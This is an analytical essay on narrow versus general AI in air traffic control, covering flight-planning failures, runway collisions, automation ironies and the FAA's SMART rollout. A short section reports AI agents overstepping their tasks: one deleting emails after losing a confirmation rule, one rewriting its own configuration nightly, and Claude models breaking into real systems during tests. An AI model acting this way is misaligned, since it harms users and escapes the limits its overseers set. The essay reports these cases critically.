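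Ecoffet and colleagues describe three levels at which the result can depart from the designer's wishes. The ideal objective is what the designer wants, including safety. The explicit incentives are what the search rewards. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents may also have incentives of their own. Biological evolution, for example, rewarded survival and reproduction, and people acquired hunger because it helped them survive. The same hunger persisted after the environment changed, and in countries where food is plentiful it no longer serves its original purpose and contributes to obesity.

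In a directed search, the explicit incentive is usually an attempt to state the ideal objective directly. In an open-ended search, it may be little more than a guess about what encourages creativity, which leaves more room for error. To illustrate the dilemma, the researchers imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, which speeds up discovery but might also spread knowledge of new weapons. The other decides what each scientist may work on and whom they may tell, which is safer but likely to miss the ideas it needs. The researchers don't claim to know the right balance, and they leave open the possibility that open-ended searches have regular patterns that designers could learn to predict and use.

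*Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) argues more firmly that safety research has to come before open-ended AI agents are deployed. It adopts the definition by Hughes and colleagues, which requires a system to keep producing novelties. Unpredictability is therefore part of what makes a system open-ended, so a designer can't remove it and keep the system open-ended.

They then apply this to safety checks. Let Rₜ(A) be the harm that an observer at time t expects product A to cause. The observer approves A if Rₜ(A) ≤ ε, where ε is the largest acceptable risk. A check at time t fails to protect people later if an early product meets this limit but a later one, A*, has Rₜ(A*) > ε. A single test before deployment may therefore be a poor guide to what the system will produce a year later.

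The definition doesn't imply harm. An endless series of new chess openings would be unpredictable without hurting anyone, and Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't determine whether a system's products match human values. They also consider programs that maximise a fixed reward easier to predict than open-ended systems, though the carrier landing program is a reason not to rely too much on that difference.

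This argument is strongest against systems that keep changing in use, which the draft aviation standard leaves out. It is much weaker against a fixed program that improvises one plan in an emergency, because somebody could check the plan before any aircraft followed it, and the program would not change afterward.

### Agents that go beyond their task

Unexpected behaviour matters more when a system is free to act, because the behaviour has effects before anyone can check it. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent built with OpenClaw, software that lets a language model operate a person's accounts. The user had told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting on an email inbox. When the agent's record of the conversation became too long, the software condensed it and lost that instruction. The agent carried on with its task and began deleting emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely.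 In another reported case, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour two weeks later.

More serious incidents happened during cybersecurity tests in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

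One agent was supposed to deal with an inbox, and the Claude models were supposed to complete exercises in a closed environment. The limits on these tasks existed only in the instructions or the testers' assumptions, and the agents were able to reach beyond them. A model with no outside connection could have made the same misjudgement without breaking into anything. The incidents are evidence against relying on a task description to keep a general agent on its task, but they can't show how often agents go too far, because nobody has published a count of the tests that went as planned.

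### Breadth, search and freedom to act

Three changes to Agent Mallard would each make it less predictable in a different way. The first is to give it more kinds of work, such as answering pilots' questions and negotiating with airlines. It would then have many more possible outputs, and testers would have many more kinds of input to cover. If it did the new work with a general language model, training it for one job might also change how it did the others. This unpredictability comes from breadth, and a narrow design removes much of it.

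Suppose Mallard kept its single job but could invent remedies instead of choosing them from a list. It would still issue the same kinds of instruction, so each step would be as bounded as before. But nobody could know in advance what sequence of instructions it would find, or whether the plan would solve the conflict or only exploit a flaw in the simulator. This unpredictability comes from search, and narrowing the job does little to reduce it. If the search continued after deployment and changed the program itself, earlier tests would also become less informative.

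Finally, suppose the developers connected the program to the radio without changing it. Its first instruction in any given situation would be the same. However, aircraft would respond, sometimes late or incorrectly, and the program would then have to handle situations that its own instructions had created. Those situations might be unlike any in its tests, and a mistake would reach the pilot before a controller could remove it. Freedom to act would cause these problems even in a program with no breadth or creativity.

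## What happens when routine work stops being routine

Air traffic controllers routinely deal with pilots who respond late or incorrectly, but occasionally something happens that no procedure covers. The case for narrow systems depends on such events being rare and on someone else being able to handle them.

Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer at Penn State, challenged this view of the job in 2024. She argued that automation can perform only the functions its designers planned, and that controllers matter most when conditions are worst. In her example, a pilot can't tell whether the landing gear is down. The controller asks the pilot to fly low past the tower, looks at the wheels, and has fire trucks stand by for the landing.

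Part of this is out of date as a claim about AI. Language models can respond sensibly to situations nobody planned for, and in 2026 AI agents found proofs using methods nobody had given them. A current model could probably suggest the low pass.

But some of the argument applies to any fixed design, however clever. Designers decide what information reaches the system, what it can do, and what happens when those aren't enough. A program connected only to radar can't look at an aircraft's wheel, and one that can only send instructions to aircraft can't call out a fire truck. A general model with the same connections might think of doing both and still be unable to do either.

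Uncertainty about landing gear is also a familiar problem, so designers could add it to a narrow system's list and put a camera on the tower. Pritchett's argument is stronger for surprises that designers can't foresee. Nobody can count those in advance, but past failures give some idea of what they look like.

### One flight plan stops two computers

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year, a single flight plan stopped the software that supplies British controllers with details of approaching flights. The fullest account is the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel appointed by the Civil Aviation Authority, Britain's aviation regulator.

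The flight was from Los Angeles to Paris. Its plan followed international rules and listed waypoints, the named positions that define a route. Eurocontrol's computers added more waypoints, as they normally do, and sent the plan to NATS, where software had to pick out the part of the route in UK airspace.

The software found the entry point and began looking for the exit. It rejected the first two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them and they weren't in the airline's original plan. The next was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The software accepted it because DVL appeared in the original plan, but in that plan the code stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another.

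The aircraft now appeared to leave the UK long before it arrived. The software was designed to disconnect itself when it produced an impossible result like this, so that corrupt data couldn't reach controllers. A backup in a separate room, with its own power supply and data feed, took over. But it ran the same software on identical hardware, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. Both systems had stopped within about 20 seconds.

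The backup was mainly for hardware faults. When the fault was in the software, the software's repeatability was a disadvantage, because the same input would always produce the same failure.

Controllers could carry on for a while because their system stored flight data for the next four hours. Staff could also enter and correct plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, compared with the 700 to 800 the software handled at busy times. From 11:00, flow managers limited UK traffic to 360 flights an hour, and by 13:00 the limit was 30.

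Restarting the software didn't help because a separate messaging system kept the unprocessed plan at the front of its queue and sent it again whenever engineers restored the connection. The specialist on call was at home and took an hour and a half to reach the control centre. The team waited more than three hours to call a design expert and more than four to call the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft. The manufacturer's engineers estimated that they found the solution within 30 minutes, and they had the plan moved out of the queue.

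Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, almost six hours after it had stopped, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed for over three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. The panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. The software had failed safely, as its designers intended, but it couldn't skip one bad plan and process the rest.

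### Creative reasoning or an ordinary check

An ordinary check would have prevented the failure by making the software ignore any duplicate waypoint that came before the aircraft entered UK airspace. NATS had specified that the software must cope with duplicates, but the coding was more complex than expected and the manufacturer missed that check.

Tests in June 2024 showed that the 2018 version of the software would have kept running. It had a different check, which would have detected that the result was invalid, sent the plan to a person and continued processing the others. The manufacturer left that check out when it rewrote much of the software in 2021, and NATS hadn't known the check existed.

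NATS defended the decision to let the software stop. The program couldn't determine whether one plan or many were faulty, and discarding a plan might corrupt what followed, because later messages can amend earlier ones. After long discussions, the CAA panel still concluded that the design should have included a better response, such as quarantining the plan.

A check for duplicate waypoints deals with only one known cause of failure. Quarantine can cover others, because the software only has to detect that it can't process a plan, whatever the reason. Designers can therefore prepare a fixed program for some faults they haven't foreseen, as long as the program has something safe to do with the cases it can't handle. It can safely set aside a flight plan for a person to review, but it can't delay a response to two aircraft on converging paths.

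The software's good record was also weaker evidence than it looked. It had processed over 15 million plans since 2018 without this problem occurring. By the 3/n rule for tests without a failure, that gives 95% confidence only that fewer than one plan in 5 million would cause it. At about 3 million plans a year, a failure every 20 months would have been consistent with the record. Part of the record also came from the 2018 version, which had the extra check.

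More general reasoning might have sped up the repair, because the engineers had to work out why each restart failed. The panel found that the engineers lacked clear documentation of how the systems were connected. A language model with access to the code and fault logs might have identified the problem plan sooner, but calling the manufacturer earlier might also have helped them do so.

### Closing American airspace

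On 11 September 2001, the unusual event came from outside the air traffic system, and checking the system's data would not have dealt with it. After two hijacked aircraft hit the World Trade Center, the FAA banned all civilian departures. Shortly after another hit the Pentagon, it ordered the more than 4,500 aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport. By 12:16, less than three hours after the Pentagon attack, controllers had cleared the sky of commercial and private flights. *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), an account from the US National Archives, describes this as the first unplanned shutdown of the country's airspace.

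Ben Sliney, the national operations manager at the FAA's command centre, gave the order. The official commission on the attacks, quoted by 911plus, called the order unprecedented and noted that the aircraft landed without incident. Controllers also diverted 120 flights from overseas to Canada, according to AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001).

The shutdown relied partly on decades-old preparation, although people often describe it as improvised. The FAA and the military had a 1971 plan for diverting civilian aircraft in an air defence emergency (AIN, 2007). *Command Cells Speed Airspace Reactivation* describes how commanders activated only a limited version of the plan, which made it easier to get military, police and firefighting aircraft flying again.

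The landings also relied on familiar skills. A person involved in the decision told Deseret News (2025) that controllers already knew how to find airports and put aircraft in sequence, but that the scale had changed. Controllers normally aim to get each flight to its destination, but that morning their new goal was to get every flight onto the ground.

A narrow program could have helped keep the aircraft apart, and might have worked out landing sequences faster than people did. But someone would have had to tell it that destinations no longer mattered, and its designers would have had to provide a way to do that. Choosing the new goal took very little computation, but it required people who understood what was happening outside the air traffic system and had the authority to act on it.

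Improvisation worked less well against the hijackings. According to Aviation Week's *FAA, NORAD Improvised Sept. 11 Responses, Commission Staff Finds*, operating staff at the FAA and the North American air defence command improvised their responses, "however ineffective". The successful landings are therefore a poor guide to how often improvisation succeeds, even among experienced staff on the same morning.

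### Alarms that stayed silent

Automatic alarms can protect people from their own mistakes only if the situation fits what the alarms' designers assumed. On 22 March 2026, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 hit a fire truck while landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both pilots died and 39 other people went to hospital, according to *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026), a summary from the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency.

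According to the NTSB's preliminary report, as described in AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*, a controller cleared the jet to land at 23:35:07. The controller cleared the truck and the vehicles behind it to cross the same runway at 23:37:04, when the jet was about a quarter of a mile away and 130 feet above the ground. Eight seconds later, the controller told the truck to stop, and did so again eight seconds after that. Funk (2026) reports in *NTSB says firefighter heard 'stop, stop' before LaGuardia collision* that a firefighter in the truck heard the first warning but didn't know who it was for. By the time he realised, the truck was on the runway.

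LaGuardia's ASDE-X surveillance system is supposed to warn controllers of such conflicts, but it gave no alert. None of the seven emergency vehicles had a transponder, which broadcasts a vehicle's identity and position. They were also close together, and the system couldn't distinguish all of them as separate targets. It therefore couldn't match the truck's path with the jet's and didn't predict a collision.

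The same kind of system had given no alert at New York's Kennedy Airport in April 2024, for a different reason. One controller cleared a Swiss Air jet for take-off, and another cleared four airliners to cross its runway. The NTSB's *Events occurred in New York City and Burbank, California* (2024) explains that the system counts an aircraft as departing only once it passes set thresholds for both speed and acceleration. The Swiss crew saw the traffic and stopped before reaching it.

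Both cases show the limits of a fixed alarm, but not a need for creative reasoning. At LaGuardia, anyone who could see the jet and the truck approaching the same spot would have known that the truck should stop. ASDE-X needed better data, which transponders could have provided. A narrow program that transcribed the radio might also have detected that a controller had cleared a jet to land and then, moments before it arrived, cleared a truck to cross the same runway.

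The collision is also a reason for caution about relying on people as the fallback, because an emergency can overload the same people who are supposed to catch mistakes. Two controllers were on duty. One was handling an emergency on another aircraft, which left the other to transmit on two frequencies at once. The fire truck was on its way to that emergency, and delays had more than doubled the number of flights scheduled for that time of night. Two other controllers had left about an hour early, according to an unnamed official quoted in La Nación's *2 LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work an hour early*. Investigators haven't yet determined the cause, and their final report will probably come out in 2027.

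Automation has also rescued people from human error. At Burbank, California, in February 2023, a controller's instructions brought two passenger jets too close together. The collision avoidance equipment in both cockpits issued its own instructions, which didn't depend on the cause of the controller's mistake. The crews followed those instructions, and the aircraft came no closer than about 1,700 feet.

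### The person kept for emergencies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why an arrangement that pairs a narrow program with a human controller may get worse over time, even though it seems to solve the problem by letting the program do the routine work and the person handle everything else. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about factories and power plants, where operators monitored automatic controls and took over when something went wrong.

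She pointed out that designers who consider people unreliable try to remove them from a system, but leave them the tasks the designers can't work out how to automate. Those tasks tend to be the hardest, and operators have to do them with less practice than before.

Some of the loss is in physical skill. An experienced operator changes a process with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may start overshooting again, when the plant is already behaving strangely.

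Knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators wouldn't have those skills.

Air traffic controllers could quickly lose practice at resolving conflicts if a program took over the routine ones. Suppose a controller resolves 20 conflicts a shift, and a program takes over all but one in every thousand. The controller then resolves one conflict every 50 shifts, and it will be one the program couldn't handle.

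Even a skilled person needs time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Medium-term conflict detection gives controllers at most about 20 minutes' warning, so a controller who hadn't been following the traffic could need most of that time to catch up.

Having someone watch the program all day isn't a good solution, because experiments on attention found that even highly motivated people can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm isn't working. At LaGuardia, silence from the alarm could have meant either that the runway was safe or that the system couldn't track the trucks.

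Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in giving decisions to a computer because it makes them better than people do, then asking people to check them. If the computer processes more factors than a person can, and does so faster, people can't verify each decision as it is made. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

A narrow program with a human fallback is therefore a general system in which the person supplies the general ability. That person may lose skill, even while the program works as well as it did when engineers installed it. Bieger and Thórisson wanted a learning system for arrival control that would call a person when unsure, but even that system would depend on the person still being able to do the job.

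A manual fallback can also fail because there is too much work. After the 2023 failure, NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to process 80% as many plans by hand as the software did, and expected that they would make more errors. The panel agreed that this wasn't worthwhile. Once software allows far more traffic than people could handle alone, people can take over safely only if most flights stay on the ground.

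### Keeping the fallback in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Operators at one automated plant she knew of already wanted to do this, and managers had to be present at night to stop them from switching the process to manual. In air traffic control, this would mean giving up some of the program's benefits on ordinary days so that controllers perform better when something goes wrong.

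The British failure is some indirect evidence that regular practice helps. Staff at the Swanwick control centre routinely entered by hand the few plans that the software rejected, and when the software stopped, they kept the service safe, though at less than a tenth of the usual rate. Staff at the Prestwick centre also had terminals but used them only for minor edits and hadn't been trained to enter full plans. The panel also recommended regular rehearsals for airlines, airports and controllers. A report on a 2014 failure had already criticised the lack of planning for major incidents.

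Simulators let people practise emergencies without endangering anyone. Bainbridge cites experiments in which simple pictures were enough to teach people to recognise some faults, but trainees needed a simulator that changed over time to learn faults that developed over time. Learning to recognise known faults wasn't enough to prepare people for unknown ones.

Trainers can't simulate a fault that nobody has imagined, but they can use events the trainee doesn't know about and teach general strategies instead of a fixed response to each event. Language models might help make these events more varied, since Gould and colleagues have already used them to design practice traffic. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

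A general AI adviser with fixed parameters wouldn't forget unused skills, as people can, and it could read the recent history of a sector in seconds. But somebody still has to judge its advice. Bainbridge thought that people following a computer's advice would react more slowly than those who worked out their own actions, and would get no practice in thinking for themselves. She mentions a 1980 study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

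Modern advisers are far more capable than the computers in that study, so its result may not apply to them. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* suggests that AI could alert tired or busy controllers to conflicts and subtle anomalies they might miss, and describes an assistant called Aimee that NATS is testing at Heathrow. Testing such a tool on a normal day wouldn't show whether controllers who have used it for years can still manage without it. Strauch's later review, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, credits Bainbridge with predicting problems that have since led to accidents. To find out whether an AI adviser avoids these problems, researchers would have to give long-term users an unfamiliar emergency in a simulator, sometimes with the adviser switched off and sometimes with it giving bad advice.

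## How to design a narrow system that can call on a general one

A controller can safely switch off an AI adviser only if something else is keeping the aircraft apart. Proponents of a third position in the debate would therefore use general models to design and test software and advise on unusual cases, and leave narrow systems to run the traffic. Tegmark, for example, proposes using powerful networks to discover algorithms and deploying only proven conventional code. Drexler's services could be combined in a similar way.

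This takes most of the creative reasoning out of the control loop, where it would be too slow. But engineers still have to build the useful ability into the narrow system, and the system has to detect cases it can't handle.

### Software that a general model writes or tests

In the simplest method, a general model writes an ordinary program once, engineers test it, and it then runs without the model. Lawsen did this on a small scale when he asked models for a program that would print a puzzle's solution, rather than for every move.

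Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 10 million tokens while it drafts, tests and corrects a program for resolving conflicts. That takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, as much as writing 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. If the model instead answered 50 questions about every flight in the United States, it would use that much in less than seven minutes. Even a development effort hundreds of times larger would soon save more computation than it used.

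A general model may be even more useful for testing, where its mistakes do less harm. Engineers could ask it for flight plans that follow international rules but that the software might mishandle, such as one in which two waypoints share a code, and then run the software on each plan. A useless suggestion would waste only a few seconds. Testing like this might have revealed the fault that stopped Britain's flight planning system in 2023.

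If the same model writes both the program and the tests, it may misunderstand a rule the same way in both, and the faulty program will pass. Someone else should therefore write some of the tests, or at least state what the program must never do.

### Distillation and pruning

Some skills are hard to program. For example, software that monitors a tower's radio to detect when a controller clears a truck to cross in front of a landing jet would have to handle accents, noise and unusual phrasing. A general model can already do much of this, so engineers might try to extract the skill from it.

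One way is distillation, which shrank the ACAS Xu collision avoidance table into small networks. With language models and classifiers, the small model usually learns from the probabilities that the large one gives to every possible answer, and not just from its final choice. If the large model gives answer i a score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T, the "temperature", controls how evenly the probabilities are spread. Suppose the scores for turning, climbing and slowing down are 4, 2 and 0. At T = 1, the probabilities are 87%, 12% and just under 2%. At T = 2, they are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the small model learns more about which of the rejected answers came close. Its training reduces the difference between its own probabilities and the large model's. It will also copy the large model's mistakes, and it learns only from the situations that engineers choose to show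 it.

Pruning removes parts of the large network. Engineers switch off one unit at a time and measure how much the network's average error on the chosen task changes. They delete the units that matter least, then train what remains to recover lost performance. If each skill had its own units, this would produce a narrow system with the wanted skill intact and the others gone.

### Why skills are hard to isolate

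Skills in a neural network are mixed together. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied this problem in *On the creation of narrow AI*, using artificial tasks, handwritten digits and a language model. Tegmark campaigns for narrow tools, but several of the paper's results show how hard they can be to make.

The first experiment tested whether a network can learn a narrow skill from narrow data. Each network received a string of 0s and 1s and had to work out whether certain positions held an odd number of 1s. There were four simple tasks, each with its own four positions, and a combined task that used all 16. None of the 40 networks that trained only on the combined task had learned it after two billion examples. Of 40 networks that also trained on the simple tasks, 27 learned the combined one, typically within 200 million examples.

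The combined task is hard to learn directly because partial progress doesn't improve the network's score. Even after finding 15 of the 16 positions, it does no better than guessing. A network that has learned the simple tasks only needs to combine four answers. Some narrow abilities of language models may depend on broad training for a similar reason. But Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. Checking distances between aircraft doesn't need that training either, though understanding a tower's radio messages might.

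In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on two unrelated families of these tasks and tried to prune away one family. They removed as many units as they could without losing the wanted family, but a little retraining often brought back some of the unwanted one too. How much returned varied between training runs.

They got better results by training the network further on the wanted task with a penalty on its weights. This training minimises

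error + λ Σ_g √(Σ θᵢ²),

where the inner sum covers the weights θᵢ attached to one unit, the outer sum covers all the units g, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root makes it worthwhile to reduce all of an unhelpful unit's weights to zero, instead of making every weight slightly smaller. After this training, the researchers could prune more units, and they couldn't recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning.

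They then compared pruning with distillation on more natural tasks. For handwritten digits, they wanted a small network that could classify the even digits with 97% accuracy. For the same amount of data, pruning a large network produced smaller networks than distillation or training from scratch did. Only pruning could consistently reach 97% with fewer than 25 units in the hidden layers. For Python programs, they pruned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and retrained it briefly, which took much less data than distilling a new model from an 8-billion-parameter one.

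Pruning did better in the Python comparison partly because the pruned model had already had its general training, while the distilled one started from scratch. Michaud and colleagues cite earlier work in which training the small model before distillation improved the results substantially. They conclude that pruning seems more efficient for someone who already has a suitable general model, as most developers do.

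More surprisingly, removing units at random worked about as well as removing the least important ones after some retraining. The model doesn't seem to have separate "Python" and "non-Python" units, at least none that this method could find. The researchers also didn't test what else the pruned model could do. It was smaller and good at predicting Python, but it may have kept many other abilities. A developer who needs those abilities gone would have to test for them, including after retraining, and should still put software around the model that blocks any output the job doesn't need.

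Michaud and colleagues leave open whether general models are collections of many separate skills or whether their intelligence comes from a single method that they apply to everything. If the skills are separate, engineers should eventually be able to transfer the ones they want. If there is a single method, a narrow copy may never be as strong as the original.

### Sending cases to the right model

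Engineers can also leave both models intact and put software called a router in front of them. Unlike a mixture of experts, a router sends each whole case to one model or the other.

Some routers choose a model before any has tried the case. That saves time on hard cases, but the router has to judge the difficulty from the question alone. Others run the narrow system on every case and pass a case to a general model or a person only if the answer fails a check. Checking the answer suits air traffic control because a simulation can show whether a plan keeps the aircraft apart. Agent Mallard, the prototype controller, already alerts a human controller when its search fails. It could alert a general model at the same time, so the model could start work while the human was still reading the alert.

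The software can call the general system not only when a search fails, but also when its input falls outside the range it was built for, when two independently written programs disagree, or when a person asks. The narrow system's own confidence is a poor trigger by itself, because the system can fail without its confidence dropping. For example, the Go program KataGo kept playing normally while an amateur surrounded its stones.

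### What escalation costs

Suppose the narrow system costs 1 unit per case and the general one costs 1,000. The narrow system tries every case and escalates 1% of them. The average cost is

1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 11.

If the narrow system costs 1 unit per case, the general model costs 1,000, and 1% of cases escalate, the average cost is 11 units per case, about one ninetieth of the cost of sending everything to the general model. The general model accounts for 10 of those 11 units, so making the narrow system cheaper hardly helps. Halving its cost would save half a unit, while halving the number of escalations would save 5. The average would rise to 101 units if 10% of cases escalated and fall to 2 if 0.1% did. An extra check that costs 1 unit per case lowers the average cost if it prevents more than one needless escalation per thousand cases.

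Escalations also tend to come together, because one storm or broken radar affects many aircraft. Suppose a centre handles 1,000 cases an hour, and a person takes five minutes to approve the plan for each escalated case. If 1% are escalated, the ten approvals take 50 minutes. If a storm raises the share to 30%, one hour's cases require 25 hours of work. The operator can rent more computing power for the general model, but can't find two dozen more qualified controllers that afternoon. The centre has to staff for such hours or reduce traffic early enough to prevent them.

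### Unusual cases that the system doesn't recognise

The average cost of 11 contains no information about safety. Let u be the share of cases that are truly unusual, r the share of those that the system recognises, and f the share of ordinary cases that it escalates by mistake. Then

escalated share = ur + (1 − u)f,
missed share = u(1 − r).

If one case in 1,000 is unusual, and the system escalates 99% of the unusual cases and wrongly escalates 0.9% of the rest, it escalates about 1% of all cases and misses one unusual case in every 100,000 cases it handles. A much worse system, which missed every unusual case and escalated 1% of the ordinary ones at random, would cost the same to run.

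Whether one miss in 100,000 is acceptable depends on how many cases there are and what happens after a miss. The FAA handles 44,360 flights a day across the United States. If each flight involved 50 decisions, there would be about 22 misses a day. If one miss in 100 led to an accident, there would be about 80 accidents a year.

To limit accidents to one in ten years, the system could miss only about one unusual case in 81,000. By the 3/n rule, engineers would have to test it on about 243,000 unusual cases without a miss to be 95% confident of that rate. The cases would also have to be independent and as varied as the unusual events in real traffic. Nobody could assemble such a test, least of all for kinds of events that nobody has thought of.

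Making misses less dangerous is more practical. If a separate monitor caught 99% of the misses before they did harm, an acceptable miss rate would be one unusual case in 810, and about 2,400 test cases would be enough. This works only if the monitor fails for different reasons than the system does. Two programs that rely on the same position data will both miss a truck without a transponder. Engineers can also reduce u by restricting where the system operates, so that it meets fewer unusual cases.

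The tolerable rate is far higher in flow management. A miss there usually means a delay, and people have time to notice it.

### SMART, a planning tool kept apart from control

The FAA has started with flow management. Its 22 June announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), named Air Space Intelligence to build two connected systems. One is a new technological base for the national command centre, which balances traffic with capacity. The other is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories), which recommends routes and times that should prevent congestion. The contract runs for 12 years and is worth nearly $876 million, according to FedScoop. The company had already built similar software for airline dispatchers, including those at Alaska Airlines.

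SMART combines about 200 streams of data, such as weather, flight paths, airport capacity and the number of controllers on duty. Davis writes in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that it uses predictive AI and machine learning, not generative AI. It forecasts things like where traffic will build up. SMART is therefore a narrow system that calls on people rather than on a general model. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI".

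People decide whether to act on SMART's advice. FAA specialists in Washington review its output and send recommendations to the command centre in Virginia, which passes them to local facilities. Managers there decide whether to use them, according to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. Airlines can then accept or refuse a new route. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls the tool a "planning layer" and says controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely apart.

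The FAA began using SMART on 21 September 2026 around Washington's Reagan and Dulles airports and Baltimore/Washington. In October, it added the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions. On 10 November, it announced an extension to all 22 centres that control high-altitude traffic. The agency said SMART had by then helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel.

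That comes to about 30 hours of flying and 14,000 gallons in seven weeks. The FAA didn't explain how it calculated the savings or what it compared them with, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026). A reroute may save time over the old plan but be no better than the one an experienced traffic manager would have chosen.

The only acceptance figures come from Delta Air Lines, which said that FAA facilities around Atlanta had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations (*Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). The eight rejections suggest that staff weren't approving everything automatically, but the sample is small and doesn't show whether they rejected the right ones.

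A good reason to use a predictive system for this job is that the FAA can compare each forecast with the traffic and weather that followed. Energy use is a weaker reason and wouldn't rule out a general model, since the fuel saved by each reroute would far outweigh the energy the model used.

### Objections from lawmakers and unions

On 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend SMART until the agency answered questions about safety testing, training and oversight. They had heard that some safety workers learned of the launch only days in advance, or not at all. The next week, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that they also questioned the choice of crowded airspace for the first trial.

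The same letter warned that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information", according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*. Hallucination usually means a generative model inventing facts, so the word doesn't fit SMART well. But a predictive model can still wrongly forecast a gap in a storm, and the display could make that forecast look more certain than it is.

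The controllers' union said it had taken no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and couldn't judge its effect on the workforce. Jim Starnes of the flight dispatchers' union said of the tool, "we don't know yet". Dave Riley, a former controller, was less worried about AI going wrong, because controllers would still separate the aircraft. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that he doubted SMART would do much about the shortage of controllers. Federal officials said they had tested the technology in phases and trained staff before expanding it.

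Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, said much of the scepticism came from people not knowing how the tool works. "The machine never makes a decision," he said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* That addresses the fear that software will steer aircraft, but not how good the recommendations are or whether reviewers have the time and training to catch a bad one.

### The ground stop of 13 November

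Three days after the extension, the FAA stopped departures across the country for nearly five hours. Radio and radar data had become unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres while almost 3,500 aircraft were in the air, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Controllers and pilots used the frequencies and radar feeds that still worked to land the flights safely. Cancellations affected an estimated 1.5 million passengers.

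Officials attributed the failure to telecommunications equipment. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor because it doesn't feed information directly into the control system. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford later told Congress that a technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, had been trying to connect a new router to a fibre optic line without knowing the line had a fault. The technician forced the change through, and a backup copper line then flooded the network with signals. This account comes from Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

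The companies involved describe the cause differently, but none of them blamed SMART. L3Harris, which maintains the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new router, believes the device worked as the installer had configured it.

Technicians had installed the same devices on the network at least 68 times without trouble, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). By the 3/n rule, that record is consistent with a failure rate as high as one in 23 installations. The flood affected both primary and backup lines. If a narrow control program had relied on the same network to reach a general model, it could have lost its data and its access to that model at the same time.

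### The hearing of 1 December

Twenty-four House Democrats wrote to the FAA on 24 November that it had expanded SMART 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. They asked what data justified the expansion and what would keep traffic moving if SMART failed. They also cited reports that the FAA might have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. The FAA said it would reply to the lawmakers directly.

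A week later, Bedford told a House subcommittee that the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines, and had expanded it because the airlines and others wanted to try it on more routes. He said the tool ran separately from the systems in towers and control centres. He described a storm that had moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed and forced 19 flights to divert from Reagan airport. He thought SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find ways around it.

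Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford mentioned the tool's separation from control systems and a safety officer who worked with the project, but no specific benchmarks, according to MeriTalk. Rick Larsen, the committee's senior Democrat, said that if SMART really left controllers' procedures unchanged, the unions should be saying so too, but they were saying the opposite.

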